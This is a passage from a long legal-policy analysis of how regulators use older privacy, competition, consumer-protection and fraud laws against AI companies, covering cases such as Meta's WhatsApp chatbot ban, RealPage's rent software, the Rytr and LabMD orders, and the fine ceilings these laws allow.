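Companies complain that data protection authorities are turning a privacy law into a general AI law without a mandate from legislators. In September 2024, an open letter organized by Meta and signed by many European companies said that the authorities' interventions had created huge uncertainty about which data they could use for training. OpenAI said that the Italian fine undermined Italy's ambitions in AI (Gülen, 2024, *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT*). Mario Draghi, the former president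 of the European Central Bank, argued in 2025 that the GDPR had made data about 20% more expensive for European companies than for American ones.

The authorities reply that they are applying existing law to the data involved. Bertrand Pailhes of the CNIL told Reuters in 2023 that his office was looking at AI's "full range of effects," though its focus remained on data protection and privacy, as BusinessLIVE reported. The Board presented its 2024 opinion as support for responsible innovation. That summer, it had also asked governments to give data protection authorities a formal role under the AI Act, which is a more open way to gain power over AI than reading that power into the GDPR.

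The companies' complaint about training data is weak, because legislators deliberately wrote the GDPR broadly enough to cover the collection of personal data by any technology. The uncertainty comes largely from authorities disagreeing about legitimate interests, a disagreement the Commission's proposal might resolve.

The complaint is stronger when the authority is mainly concerned with what the chatbot says. The Garante objected to ChatGPT's answers to children, and in February 2023 it had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data partly because its chatbot Replika might harm emotionally fragile people. These worries are sensible, but they would be just as serious if the chatbot stored no data. Under data protection law, the authority has to base its case on things like consent forms and privacy notices, which a company can fix without making the chatbot any safer.

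De Hert and Hajduk (2024) argue in *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence* that letting authorities act on each other's subjects can strengthen people's rights if the authorities cooperate. The Italian case shows how important cooperation is, since the Garante lost its fine because it kept its case when the other authorities passed theirs to Ireland.

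## Competition law, WhatsApp and rent-setting software

A data protection authority can act against a company of any size that mishandles personal data. A competition authority can usually act only if rivals have agreed not to compete or one company has great power over a market.

### Two offences and a temporary order

Article 101 of the EU Treaty and the US Sherman Act of 1890 both forbid agreements that restrict competition. If rivals agree on a price, the agreement is almost always illegal in itself, so the enforcer doesn't have to show that customers paid more. For looser arrangements, such as swapping information about prices, courts weigh the harm against any benefits. In every case the enforcer has to prove an agreement. Two gas stations on the same corner can legally watch each other's signs and charge identical prices, as long as each decides alone.

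Article 102 bans abuse of dominance, which a company can commit on its own. Dominance itself is legal, so after defining a market and showing that the company dominates it, the authority must also prove abuse. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google had imposed unfair terms and shut out rivals. According to Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight*, the Commission suspects Google of using publishers' articles for AI answers in its search results without paying them or letting them refuse. It also suspects that Google trained its own models on YouTube videos while barring rival developers from doing the same.

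Proving all this takes years, and a rival can go out of business in the meantime. EU law therefore lets the Commission issue temporary orders, called interim measures, while it investigates. To issue one, it must show that the company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and that there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

The Commission has rarely issued interim orders. In 2001 it ordered IMS Health, a pharmaceutical data company, to license its data format to rivals. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that a court suspended the order within months and the Commission eventually withdrew it. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) suggests that this defeat discouraged the Commission from issuing another until 2019, when it acted against the chipmaker Broadcom. The next order, in June 2026, concerned AI chatbots.

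### Meta's ban on rival chatbots

Businesses can connect their computer systems to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, to answer customers there. AI companies used the same connection to offer general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity inside WhatsApp. On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban businesses whose main service is such an assistant from using it, starting January 15, 2026. A shop could still use AI to answer questions about its orders, but Meta AI would be the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp.

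Italy acted first. Its competition authority, which is separate from the Garante, had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta abused its position by giving Meta AI more prominence in WhatsApp than competing services. It widened the case to the new terms in November and ordered Meta to suspend them in December, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI* (2025). The order came before the ban was due to take effect.

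The Commission opened its own case on December 4. In February 2026 it told Meta that it might issue a temporary order for the European Economic Area, excluding Italy because of the Italian order (European Commission, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion*, 2026). On March 4 Meta let the rival assistants back in for a fee. The Commission replied in April that the fee seemed to have the same effect as the ban, and it extended its case to Italy (PPC Land, *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*). Meta then offered one month of free access.

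On June 9 the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of EU competition policy, warned that the market could tip toward one company before the investigation ended (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). She also said that half of the complainants were American AI companies.

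*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports Meta's objection that the Commission had let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free. That is a fair complaint about who benefits. Ribera replied that Meta only had to return to its own practice until January. She also said that competitors could not sustain the fee, but gave no figure, so outsiders can't judge from her remarks alone whether it was effectively a ban or just a high price.

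Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, and the court had apparently not ruled by early December. The Italian investigation was due to end on December 31, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion*.

The hardest legal issue is how badly the rivals need WhatsApp. Steptoe explains that a dominant company that has never let outsiders in generally breaks the law by refusing access only if rivals cannot do without it. This would be difficult to show here, because anybody can open ChatGPT in its own app. But abuse is easier to prove when a company withdraws access it used to give. In 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice also eased this requirement for platforms built for outsiders to use. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* applies that ruling to Meta.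 Steptoe still expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable, which seems too demanding a test given that Meta itself had opened WhatsApp to these companies.

Meta's better argument may be that the case is not urgent. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from a think tank wary of early regulation, cites the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that the big platforms have not been able to extend their dominance into AI. If so, a few years without WhatsApp might not ruin any competitor. But the Commission's claim of irreparable harm is more convincing for the smaller assistants in the case, such as Luzia and Poke, which are in a weaker position than OpenAI.

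### Why the Commission did not use the Digital Markets Act

The EU had a newer law that seemed to fit this dispute, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022. It imposes duties on seven very large companies, called gatekeepers, and the Commission has designated Meta as one of them for WhatsApp. Under the DMA, the Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove that conduct harmed competition. According to Macfarlanes, the procedure can also be quicker, and the maximum penalties are the same as in a competition case.

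The Commission seems to have left the DMA aside because it is much more specific than Article 102, though neither is an AI law. The Commission can issue a temporary order under the DMA only if a company appears to have broken one of the duties it lists, and Steptoe finds that none of them fits. The closest requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival messaging services, but an AI assistant is not a messaging service.

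Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* argues instead that the Commission could have tried the DMA's ban on gatekeepers favoring their own services. But that ban concerns ranking, indexing and crawling, as a search engine does, and Meta removed its rivals from WhatsApp rather than ranking them low.

In its April 2026 review of the DMA, the Commission briefly explained that it may also rely on competition law, "especially for new practices," and gave the WhatsApp case as an example (European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026)). According to Hausfeld, Ribera said that parts of the Google investigation, which the Commission also based on Article 102, could have worked under the DMA, but that competition law was "much more effective."

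This is awkward, since legislators passed the DMA partly because they thought competition law was too slow for digital markets. The same April review repeats that case-by-case competition enforcement would have taken much longer to achieve the DMA's results. Six weeks later the Commission used competition law to get a quick result. It could do so only through the temporary order, and the final decision on Meta could still take years.

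In July 2026, a month after the WhatsApp order, the Commission used the DMA to set out how Google must open Android to rival AI services. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, which compares the two decisions, notes that Google has until August 2027 to carry out most of the measures. The DMA suited this case because it requires gatekeepers to give outside developers the same access to an operating system as their own services get. Staff had both laws available and appear to have picked the one that fit the conduct, so habit doesn't explain the use of competition law in the WhatsApp case well.

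ICLE concludes from the DMA that open-ended standards can adapt to a changing market while detailed rules go out of date. The WhatsApp case supports this, since lawmakers did not foresee a messaging service shutting out chatbots when they wrote the DMA. But the Commission would have found it hard to obtain the Android measures under Article 102, because it would first have had to prove an abuse.

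### Landlords who shared rent-setting software

The most prominent American case concerned the other offence, an agreement between rivals. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends what rent to charge for each apartment. Landlords who used its main products gave it unpublished information, such as the rents on signed leases and the number of empty units, and the software used data from competing landlords to produce its recommendations. The newsroom ProPublica brought the practice to wide attention in 2022.

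Unpublished data matter because they can help landlords avoid competing on rent. Suppose a landlord with 100 apartments rents 90 of them at $2,000 a month and collects $180,000. If it cuts the rent to $1,900 and fills the building, it collects $190,000. But if the landlord across the street cuts its rent too, each might fill only 92 apartments and collect $174,800. Each is tempted to cut first, which is good for tenants. A program that can see the unpublished leases in both buildings can advise both landlords to stay at $2,000.

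In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage under the Sherman Act, and in January 2025 they added six large landlords as defendants. They alleged that each landlord agreed with RealPage to share its data and use the software for pricing, while competing landlords did the same, and that these agreements together weakened competition. This theory did not depend on landlords having met secretly to set rents. The suit also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software, where it had a share of about 80%.

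The complaint quoted a landlord who said of a program that used other subscribers' data, "That's classic price fixing." The department also said that the software made recommendations easier to accept than to reject, and that RealPage staff urged landlords to follow them. RealPage replied that landlords remained free to reject any recommendation and often did. This reply weakens the claim that the software set rents, but it answers the data-sharing claim less well, because a landlord who rejects a recommendation has still learned something from it about its rivals.

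In December 2024, President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month. The figure is rough because it depends on guessing what rents would have been without the software.

RealPage and the department proposed a settlement in November 2025. RealPage may still recommend rents, but it may not use competitors' unpublished data to do so. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old. It must also remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts, and accept a monitor appointed by the court. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty to the department. No court decided whether the old theory of an agreement covers landlords who deal only with a shared program.

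### The pricing-algorithm laws in New York and California

In October 2025 the New York and California legislatures amended their general competition statutes to deal with shared pricing software, without waiting for a ruling. New York's statute dates from 1899 and California's from 1907.

| Rule | Prices covered | What the enforcer can object to |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act | Any | An agreement that unreasonably restricts competition |
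| RealPage settlement | Rents recommended by RealPage | Use of competitors' unpublished data, with an exception for older data in training |
| New York law, in force since December 2025 | Residential rents | Running software that combines landlords' data and recommends rents, or setting rents by it knowingly or recklessly |
| California law, in force since January 2026 | Any | Using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing somebody to adopt the price it recommends |

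New York's law goes further than the settlement. It treats the use of such software as a form of agreement not to compete, so the attorney general has much less to prove about what the landlords intended. It also has no exception for older data. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that rent recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment and that the ban applies even to software that uses only public data.

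California's law covers every industry but leaves the enforcer more to prove. In a case about an ordinary agreement, somebody must still show that the agreement existed. The state made such cases easier to bring by lowering the standard for a complaint, so plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the companies. The provision on coercion is more novel because it can apply to a software seller who pressures a customer to accept a price.

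Both laws would cover a simple formula in a shared spreadsheet, so neither is strictly an AI law, although legislators clearly had RealPage in mind. They kept the old statutes and amended them to address the hardest part of cases like RealPage's, proving an agreement. An attorney general's office can enforce the new provisions with the lawyers and investigative powers it already has for competition cases.

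### Harms without market power or collusion

Even these laws may not cover competitors whose separate pricing programs keep prices high. In simulations that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, separate pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other did too for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The algorithms did not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. If two real shops used such programs independently, an enforcer would find high prices but probably no agreement, and in most markets neither shop would be dominant.

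The gap is wider for harms that have nothing to do with prices or rivals. If a small company's chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, competition law hardly applies, however serious the injury, because the company has no market power and has made no agreement with anyone. An enforcer would need a consumer or product claim like those the states have brought against OpenAI.

Competition law can also address some other harms, such as privacy violations, when the company responsible is dominant. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may consider a GDPR breach when assessing whether a dominant company has abused its position. The case arose after Germany's competition authority objected to the way Meta combined people's data from different services. An authority must still prove dominance, so it can't use this approach against a careless newcomer.

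More competition can also leave safety problems unsolved, or add to them. The test for a temporary order concerns harm to competition, so the Commission did not have to ask whether the assistants it was readmitting to WhatsApp were safe for teenagers. And if AI developers agreed to delay a dangerous model, a competition authority might ask whether they were limiting supply. The developers could argue that the delay benefits the public, and in the EU such benefits can sometimes justify an agreement. Their lawyers would probably still advise them to seek the authority's view before signing.

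## What earlier judgments and settlements make easier or rule out

Even when a statute is in force and seems to fit the facts, the outcome of a case under it can be hard to predict if no judge has decided a similar one. American lawyers have argued consumer protection cases for decades, so an enforcer can usually estimate how a court will respond to a new one. Nobody can do that yet for the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53.

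### What a first case is worth

An office can compare two laws by multiplying its chance of winning under each one by the value of a win, then subtracting the cost of the case. The result is the expected value, roughly the average gain if the office could bring the same case many times. The figures below are invented, and "value" means everything the office wants from a case, such as money, changes to the product and a warning to other companies.

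| Choice | Chance of winning | Value of a win | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older law | 0.7 | 50 | 5 | 30 |
| New law, never tested | 0.4 | 80 | 8 | 24 |
| New law, after one win | 0.7 | 80 | 8 | 48 |

A win under the new law is worth more, but the office is less likely to get it and has to spend more trying. If the office can bring only one case, it should use the older law, which has an expected net value of 30 (0.7 × 50 − 5), compared with 24 for the new law (0.4 × 80 − 8).

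Suppose the office expects a similar case in a few years. If it wins the first case under the new law, later judges have a ruling to follow, so its chance of winning the second rises to 0.7 and that case is worth 48. If it loses, it goes back to the older law, and the second case is worth 30. Starting with the new law is therefore worth 24 + 0.4 × 48 + 0.6 × 30 = 61.2 over the two cases, compared with 60 for using the older law twice.

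The margin is very thin. The older law would be the better choice if the chance of winning the first case under the new law were 38% instead of 40%, or if the office valued the later case at less than about five sixths of the present one. An office may well value it less, because an attorney general may face an election before the second case arrives, and the staff lawyer who loses the first may have left before anyone benefits from the second. Over five cases the new law is clearly better, at 172.8 against 150, but few people in an enforcement office can plan that far ahead.

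The calculation leaves out two things that make a first case even less attractive. First, a win also helps other offices, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. With these figures, the office that goes first gives up 6 immediately, while every other office with one such case to bring gains 7.2 on average. Second, the company can settle. The office then gets most of what it wanted but no ruling, so its chance of winning the next case may stay at 0.4. If it does, the office would go back to the older law, and the two cases would be worth only 24 + 30 = 54. A company that expects many such cases therefore has good reason to settle the first one.

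### The social media cases that the OpenAI suits copied

Zweifel-Keegan observes that the eight states that sued OpenAI used a type of legal theory that had already succeeded two months earlier against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

Nearly every attorney general in the country began cooperating on an investigation of Meta in 2021. The California Attorney General says the state then sued in 2023, accusing Meta of collecting data from children under 13, designing its platforms to drive excessive use, and lying about their safety. The state relied on its false advertising and unfair competition laws and on the federal children's privacy statute.

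The main obstacle was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) explains that the states got around it by suing over Meta's own conduct, including the design of its products and its statements about them. California's lawyer made an argument that didn't depend on any particular post, telling the jury that Meta's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm.

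Massachusetts sued Meta in state court, and on April 10, 2026, the state's highest court unanimously let the case go ahead. It was the first state high court to consider whether Section 230 blocks claims that a company knowingly addicted young users, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026). Within four weeks, a trial judge in Boston used the ruling to reject the same defense from TikTok, because the design features in the two cases mirrored each other (Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Ruled Not Immune From Massachusetts' Addiction Claims* (2026)). The state had spent years litigating Section 230 against Meta, and the resulting precedent made the defense easier to defeat in the TikTok case.

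*With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the ruling, arguing that it severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts and may eliminate it there. The objection is serious for anyone who runs a website, because almost any complaint about harmful posts can be rewritten as a complaint about the design that spread them.

Two juries also found Meta liable in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay up to $375 million in that state's case (TheWrap, *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*). In a private suit, a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a child's mental distress (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, 2026). By August the total against Meta in New Mexico was close to $1 billion.

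The multistate case went to trial in Oakland that month, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as the test states. The parties settled in the second week (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). Meta agreed to pay more than $17 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, subject to court approval. It also accepted a two-hour daily limit for children, a block on their access between midnight and 6 a.m., and an independent auditor, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026). Meta has to pay about 30% of the money only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching rules, according to EPIC.

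Phil Weiser, the Colorado attorney general, called these terms "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order." He meant it as praise, but it also means no judge has said that consumer law entitles a state to such terms. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, thinks the settlement is too weak. He told Fortune (2026) that his state had won stronger protections in court, including a direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors. New Mexico has already used a consumer case about social media to restrict AI.

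#### How much of this helps against OpenAI

The states learned from the Meta cases that a jury will listen to this theory and that a very rich company will pay to end such a case. Their lawyers also gained experience. The Meta investigation began about two years before the 2023 lawsuit, but the eight states sued OpenAI four months after several states, not necessarily the same ones, demanded documents from it.

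The legal help is much smaller. The Massachusetts high court's ruling binds only judges in Massachusetts, which is not among the eight. Judges in Arizona or Iowa may find it persuasive or ignore it. The ruling also removes a Section 230 defense that OpenAI probably needs less than Meta did, because Section 230 concerns what other people post and ChatGPT writes its own answers. It doesn't help against a First Amendment defense, because the court had agreed to review only the Section 230 issue.

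The evidence from the Meta case doesn't carry over to a case against OpenAI. According to EPIC, the states' claims relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, which they obtained through the lawsuit. Zweifel-Keegan describes the shared evidence against OpenAI as limited for now. If OpenAI's internal documents show little wrongdoing, the Meta precedent will not be enough to win the case.

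### Settlement orders that lawyers treat as case law

The FTC has built up a large body of precedent with very few judgments. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) argue that the agency's privacy settlement orders work like common law, which judges develop case by case. By then the FTC had issued more than 170 privacy complaints. Solove and Hartzog reviewed 154 of them and found that all but six had settled and only one case had produced a court opinion.

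A settlement order binds only the company that signs it, but Solove and Hartzog argue that FTC orders also influence other companies and later cases. The FTC publishes each order with its complaint, and privacy lawyers read both closely and warn their clients against the same conduct. FTC staff cite earlier complaints and orders to justify the new cases they propose, and new orders rarely contradict old ones. A former FTC lawyer told Solove and Hartzog that the agency would sometimes wait to see whether an order got enough attention before bringing another case of the same kind.

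The FTC had to use cases to tell companies what it expected, because the procedure Congress set for making general rules under Section 5 is so slow that the agency hardly used it for decades.

Companies settle partly because they usually don't have to pay or admit wrongdoing. The FTC also picks cases it expects to win. David Vladeck, who used to run its consumer protection bureau, said that staff "wouldn't bring a close case to the Commission." This makes the agency's record look stronger than it is. If the FTC avoids close cases and companies avoid court, outsiders can learn little from a long run of settlements about what a judge would accept.

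Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, and his adviser Jan Rybnicek also wrote an article calling the case-by-case method a failure and asking for formal guidelines, according to PogoWasRight's *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*. Their article was about the competition half of Section 5, where companies had waited a century for a definition, so the criticism applies less directly to privacy.

#### Rite Aid

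The FTC's December 2023 order against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, shows how the agency can extend such a body of orders to AI. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. It loaded poor pictures into the system and did not test its accuracy. Because of false matches, employees followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of others, and one of the people they searched was an 11-year-old girl.

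The FTC treated this as an unfair practice. It had already made the same argument in its data security cases, accusing companies of exposing customers to foreseeable harm by neglecting reasonable precautions. Here the neglected precautions included testing the software and training the staff. The facts also met the three-part test fairly easily. People suffered real injuries, they couldn't avoid a system they didn't know about, and the benefits would not have shrunk much if Rite Aid had checked its matches.

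Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them. The FTC had already required the deletion of algorithms in a 2021 order against a photo app called Everalbum.

Congress has passed no law on facial recognition, but a store that wants to use it now has a fairly detailed account of what the FTC considers careless. No judge tested the FTC's theory, though, and the agency's settlement with IntelliVision about a year later returned to a simpler one. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *AI and the Law*, IntelliVision had claimed that the facial recognition software it sold was free of racial and gender bias, and the FTC called that claim deceptive.

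### The Rytr order, which lasted a year

Rytr, the company in Operation AI Comply's fake-review case, sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for producing customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the feature produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input, and that some subscribers had generated thousands of them. In December 2024 the Commission approved a settlement order that banned Rytr from offering any such service. Two of the five commissioners dissented.

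In December 2025 the Commission cancelled the order. Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters, had since become chairman, and the AI Action Plan had told the agency to reconsider past orders. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives legal reasons, which matter more for later cases.

The FTC had first accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people. The Commission now said that this theory applies only when a supplier gives sellers deceptive advertising, sells a product that is deceptive by nature, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The new majority found none of these in the complaint, because the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew what its customers did with the reviews or that anyone had published one.

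The FTC had also called the service unfair. The majority replied that the complaint identified no likely injury to consumers and offered no evidence for its claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use. It also repeated Ferguson's warning that the theory would condemn the makers of pencils, typewriters and anything else that could help somebody write a false advertisement.

A judge might well have dismissed the case because the staff hadn't linked it to a published review. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil doesn't make up product details the writer never mentioned. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for a user to generate thousands of reviews. With a few more months of work, the staff might have found the published fakes and had a decent case about what Rytr should have known.

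No court will rule on either version of the FTC's view, because Rytr consented to both the first order and its removal, so nobody had a reason to appeal. This is the main weakness of the case law that Solove and Hartzog describe. If the company agrees, a new FTC majority can cancel a settlement order with a six-page document, which it can't do to an appeals court's judgment.

The cancellation will probably affect which cases the staff propose. A complaint against the maker of a general tool over what customers do with it now has to overcome the Commission's own published reasoning. Complaints about false claims for AI products don't face that obstacle. In the same document, the Commission promises more of them and cites its case against DoNotPay, which sold the "AI Lawyer" service. The false-claims theory, the oldest and plainest under Section 5, is therefore stronger than before, at least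 by comparison.

### LabMD and the order that was too vague

LabMD, a medical testing company, was one of the few companies that refused to settle with the FTC. A billing manager had installed a music-sharing program on her work computer, and it exposed a file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 9,300 people. The FTC issued its complaint in 2013. An administrative judge dismissed it because the agency had not proved that injury was likely, but in 2016 the full Commission overruled him and ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

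In June 2018 the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the order against LabMD. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that the company's poor security was an unfair practice, but they objected to the order because it banned nothing in particular and instead held the company to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness."

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit used an imaginary hearing to explain the problem. The FTC accuses LabMD of violating the order because its security program lacks some measure, x. An expert for the FTC testifies that a reasonable program needs x, and an equally qualified expert for the company testifies that it doesn't. Nothing in the order tells the judge which expert is right. If the judge sides with the FTC anyway, the agency can come back for y and then z, until the court is helping to run the company. Each violation could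 cost LabMD up to $41,484, and the judges thought it unfair to punish anyone for breaking a rule that nobody could state.

LabMD won without a decision on whether it had broken the law, as OpenAI did in the Rome court. By then LabMD had gone out of business.

The wording that failed was common. Solove and Hartzog had listed comprehensive programs among the standard terms of the FTC's privacy settlements, and companies had signed them for years. An appeals court rejected the wording the first time a company challenged it there. But Hartzog and Solove (2018) called the ruling narrow and "far from crippling," and the FTC responded by making its data security orders more specific.

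The ruling matters more for AI than for data security because there is less agreement about what a careful developer does. Suppose the FTC wins an unfairness case against a chatbot company and orders it to run a "reasonable" safety testing program. The company would cite LabMD and have a good argument. The FTC could name the tests instead, but the company might have replaced the model the staff chose them for by the time the order was final.

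In the same opinion, the judges also wrote that once the FTC litigates a case and proves that a practice is unfair, the practice becomes in effect an addition to Section 5, just like a formal rule. A settlement can't do that, so an agency that wants a lasting rule about some AI practice has a reason to take at least one strong case to judgment.

### Two hackers and a forgery law

An older law can also fail completely. In the mid-1980s two British journalists, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen, used other people's identification numbers and passwords to get into Prestel, an early online service run by British Telecom, and reached Prince Philip's mailbox. Britain had no law against hacking, so prosecutors charged them under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981.

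Forgery requires a false "instrument," and the Act's definition of an instrument included discs, tapes and other devices that store information electronically. The prosecution relied on this definition to argue that the men had created a false instrument when they typed somebody else's password, because the computer briefly held the password while checking it. A jury convicted them in 1986 and the judge fined them.

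The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions the following year and criticized the attempt to force the facts into an Act that Parliament had not designed for them. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed. It ruled that a computer that holds a password for a moment and then erases it has not recorded or stored it in the ordinary sense, so there was no instrument and no forgery. The judges left it to Parliament to decide whether hacking should be a crime, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 made unauthorized access to a computer an offence.

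The prosecutors lost, and the expected-value calculation would record only the cost of the case. But the loss also had a benefit, because afterwards nobody could claim that existing law was enough. Rytr's case had no such benefit for fake reviews, because no court ruled. Supporters of a new law can't point to a judgment that the old one falls short, and opponents can still say that Section 5 covers the worst cases.

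The texts also differ. The forgery prosecutors had to prove there was a false instrument, and their case ended when the judges found none. The words "unfair or deceptive" don't require any such object, so an enforcer who loses one case under that broad statute can usually try again with different facts or a different argument. That helps the enforcer but can leave everybody else uncertain for years.

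### Fraud law as a stopgap

American prosecutors have long used the broad federal mail fraud law of 1872 in this way. It makes it a crime to use the mail to carry out a scheme to defraud. In 1974 the Supreme Court considered whether the law applied to Thomas Maze, who had taken his roommate's credit card and car and stayed in motels from California to Florida. The motels mailed the sales slips to the bank that had issued the card.

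The Court ruled for Maze, five to four, because the statute requires the mailing to serve the scheme, and his scheme was complete when he checked out of each motel. The mailed slips only made him more likely to be caught.

Dissenting in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Maze* (1974), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that when a new kind of fraud appears, the mail fraud statute becomes "a stopgap device" until Congress can pass a law aimed at the problem. He noted that prosecutors had used it against crooked securities dealers before the Securities Act of 1933, against loan sharks before Congress acted in 1968, against sellers of worthless land, and against credit card thieves.

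Burger's account resembles what has happened with AI so far, including the European response to the Grok images, but he chose four examples that support it, all of which ended with a new statute. He had no reason to list frauds for which Congress never passed one, and in those cases the old law was not a stopgap. "Temporary" is also a loose description, since lawyers were writing about mail fraud cases against loan sharks by 1945, 23 years before the specific law.

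Maze's own case doesn't fit the pattern well either. Congress had already made credit card fraud a federal crime in 1970, before his trip, so the government was not waiting for a new law. But the new law covered only purchases totaling $5,000 or more, and the four charges against Maze came to $301.85. According to his lawyers, Congress had added the threshold at the Justice Department's request. The department then prosecuted him under the older mail fraud law, which had no minimum. The majority did not rely on the 1970 law, but it said that if the mail fraud law didn't cover a scheme, Congress would have to act, not the Court.

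Prosecutors kept using the mail fraud statute even where more specific laws also applied. Burger noted that mail fraud counts were still common in securities indictments forty years after the Securities Act, and the encyclopedia article *Federal Mail Fraud Act* describes the statute as still playing an important auxiliary role. When both kinds of law apply, prosecutors often charge both so that a jury can still convict on one count if it doubts the other. A state attorney general with an AI statute and a consumer statute could likewise use both.

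## Penalties and court orders

Even when enforcers expect to win a case, they have to consider what winning would bring. One explanation for their reliance on older laws is that they choose laws under which someone has already collected penalties. The evidence for this is fairly good in a few very large cases and weak in ordinary ones.

### The highest penalties on paper

European laws usually cap a fine at a share of the company's worldwide annual sales. American consumer statutes set a maximum for each violation and leave a judge or jury to count the violations.

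| Law | Kind | Highest penalty | Ceiling for a company with €20 billion in turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | Older | 10% of turnover | €2 billion |
| AI Act, bans | AI-specific | 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher | €1.4 billion |
| GDPR | Older | 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher | €800 million |
| AI Act, general-purpose AI models | AI-specific | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million |
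| State consumer statutes | Older | Mostly $1,000 to $50,000 per violation | Depends on the count |
| Section 5 | Older | Nothing for a first breach; about $53,000 per violation of an order | Depends on the count |
| SB 53 | AI-specific | $1 million per violation | Depends on the count |

If a company with €20 billion in annual turnover sells a nudification tool, its maximum fine is €1.4 billion (7%) under the AI Act and €800 million (4%) under the GDPR. A careless model developer of the same size faces at most €600 million (3%) under the AI Act, which is less than the GDPR maximum. An authority that looked only at maximum fines would therefore use the AI Act against the first company and the GDPR against the second.

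Older laws therefore don't always allow larger penalties, but enforcers have already used them. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. That was roughly 1% of Meta's turnover, about a quarter of the maximum. No one had been fined under the AI Act by early December 2026, so nobody can say whether an authority would seek 7% of turnover or 0.1%, or how a court would rule on the fine.

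The comparison changes for small companies. The GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million whenever 4% of turnover is less than that, even for a company with €2 million in sales. The AI Act gives small businesses the lower of its two limits, which for the same company is 7% of €2 million, or €140,000. The EU wrote its ban on nudification apps partly with small websites in mind. Because the victims' photographs are personal data, an authority that pursues such a site may be able to impose a far larger fine under the GDPR.

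### How small penalties add up

The penalties in American consumer statutes look modest. The National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Protection in the States* (2018) lists maximums from $1,000 for a first violation in states such as Maryland and Pennsylvania to $50,000 in Illinois, where the state must show an intent to defraud. Some of these may have changed since. Crowell & Moring's *State UDAP Laws are a Treasure Trove of Civil Penalties* gives $2,500 for California and $10,000 per willful violation for Arizona.

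The New Mexico verdict against Meta shows how penalties grow when they are counted per person. The state asked for the $5,000 maximum on each of two counts for 207,800 teenagers who used the sites every month, or just over $2 billion, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). The jury instead applied the maximum on both counts to 37,500 teenagers, which came to $375 million. One juror told reporters that the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers but thought each child was worth the full amount, according to Newsday.

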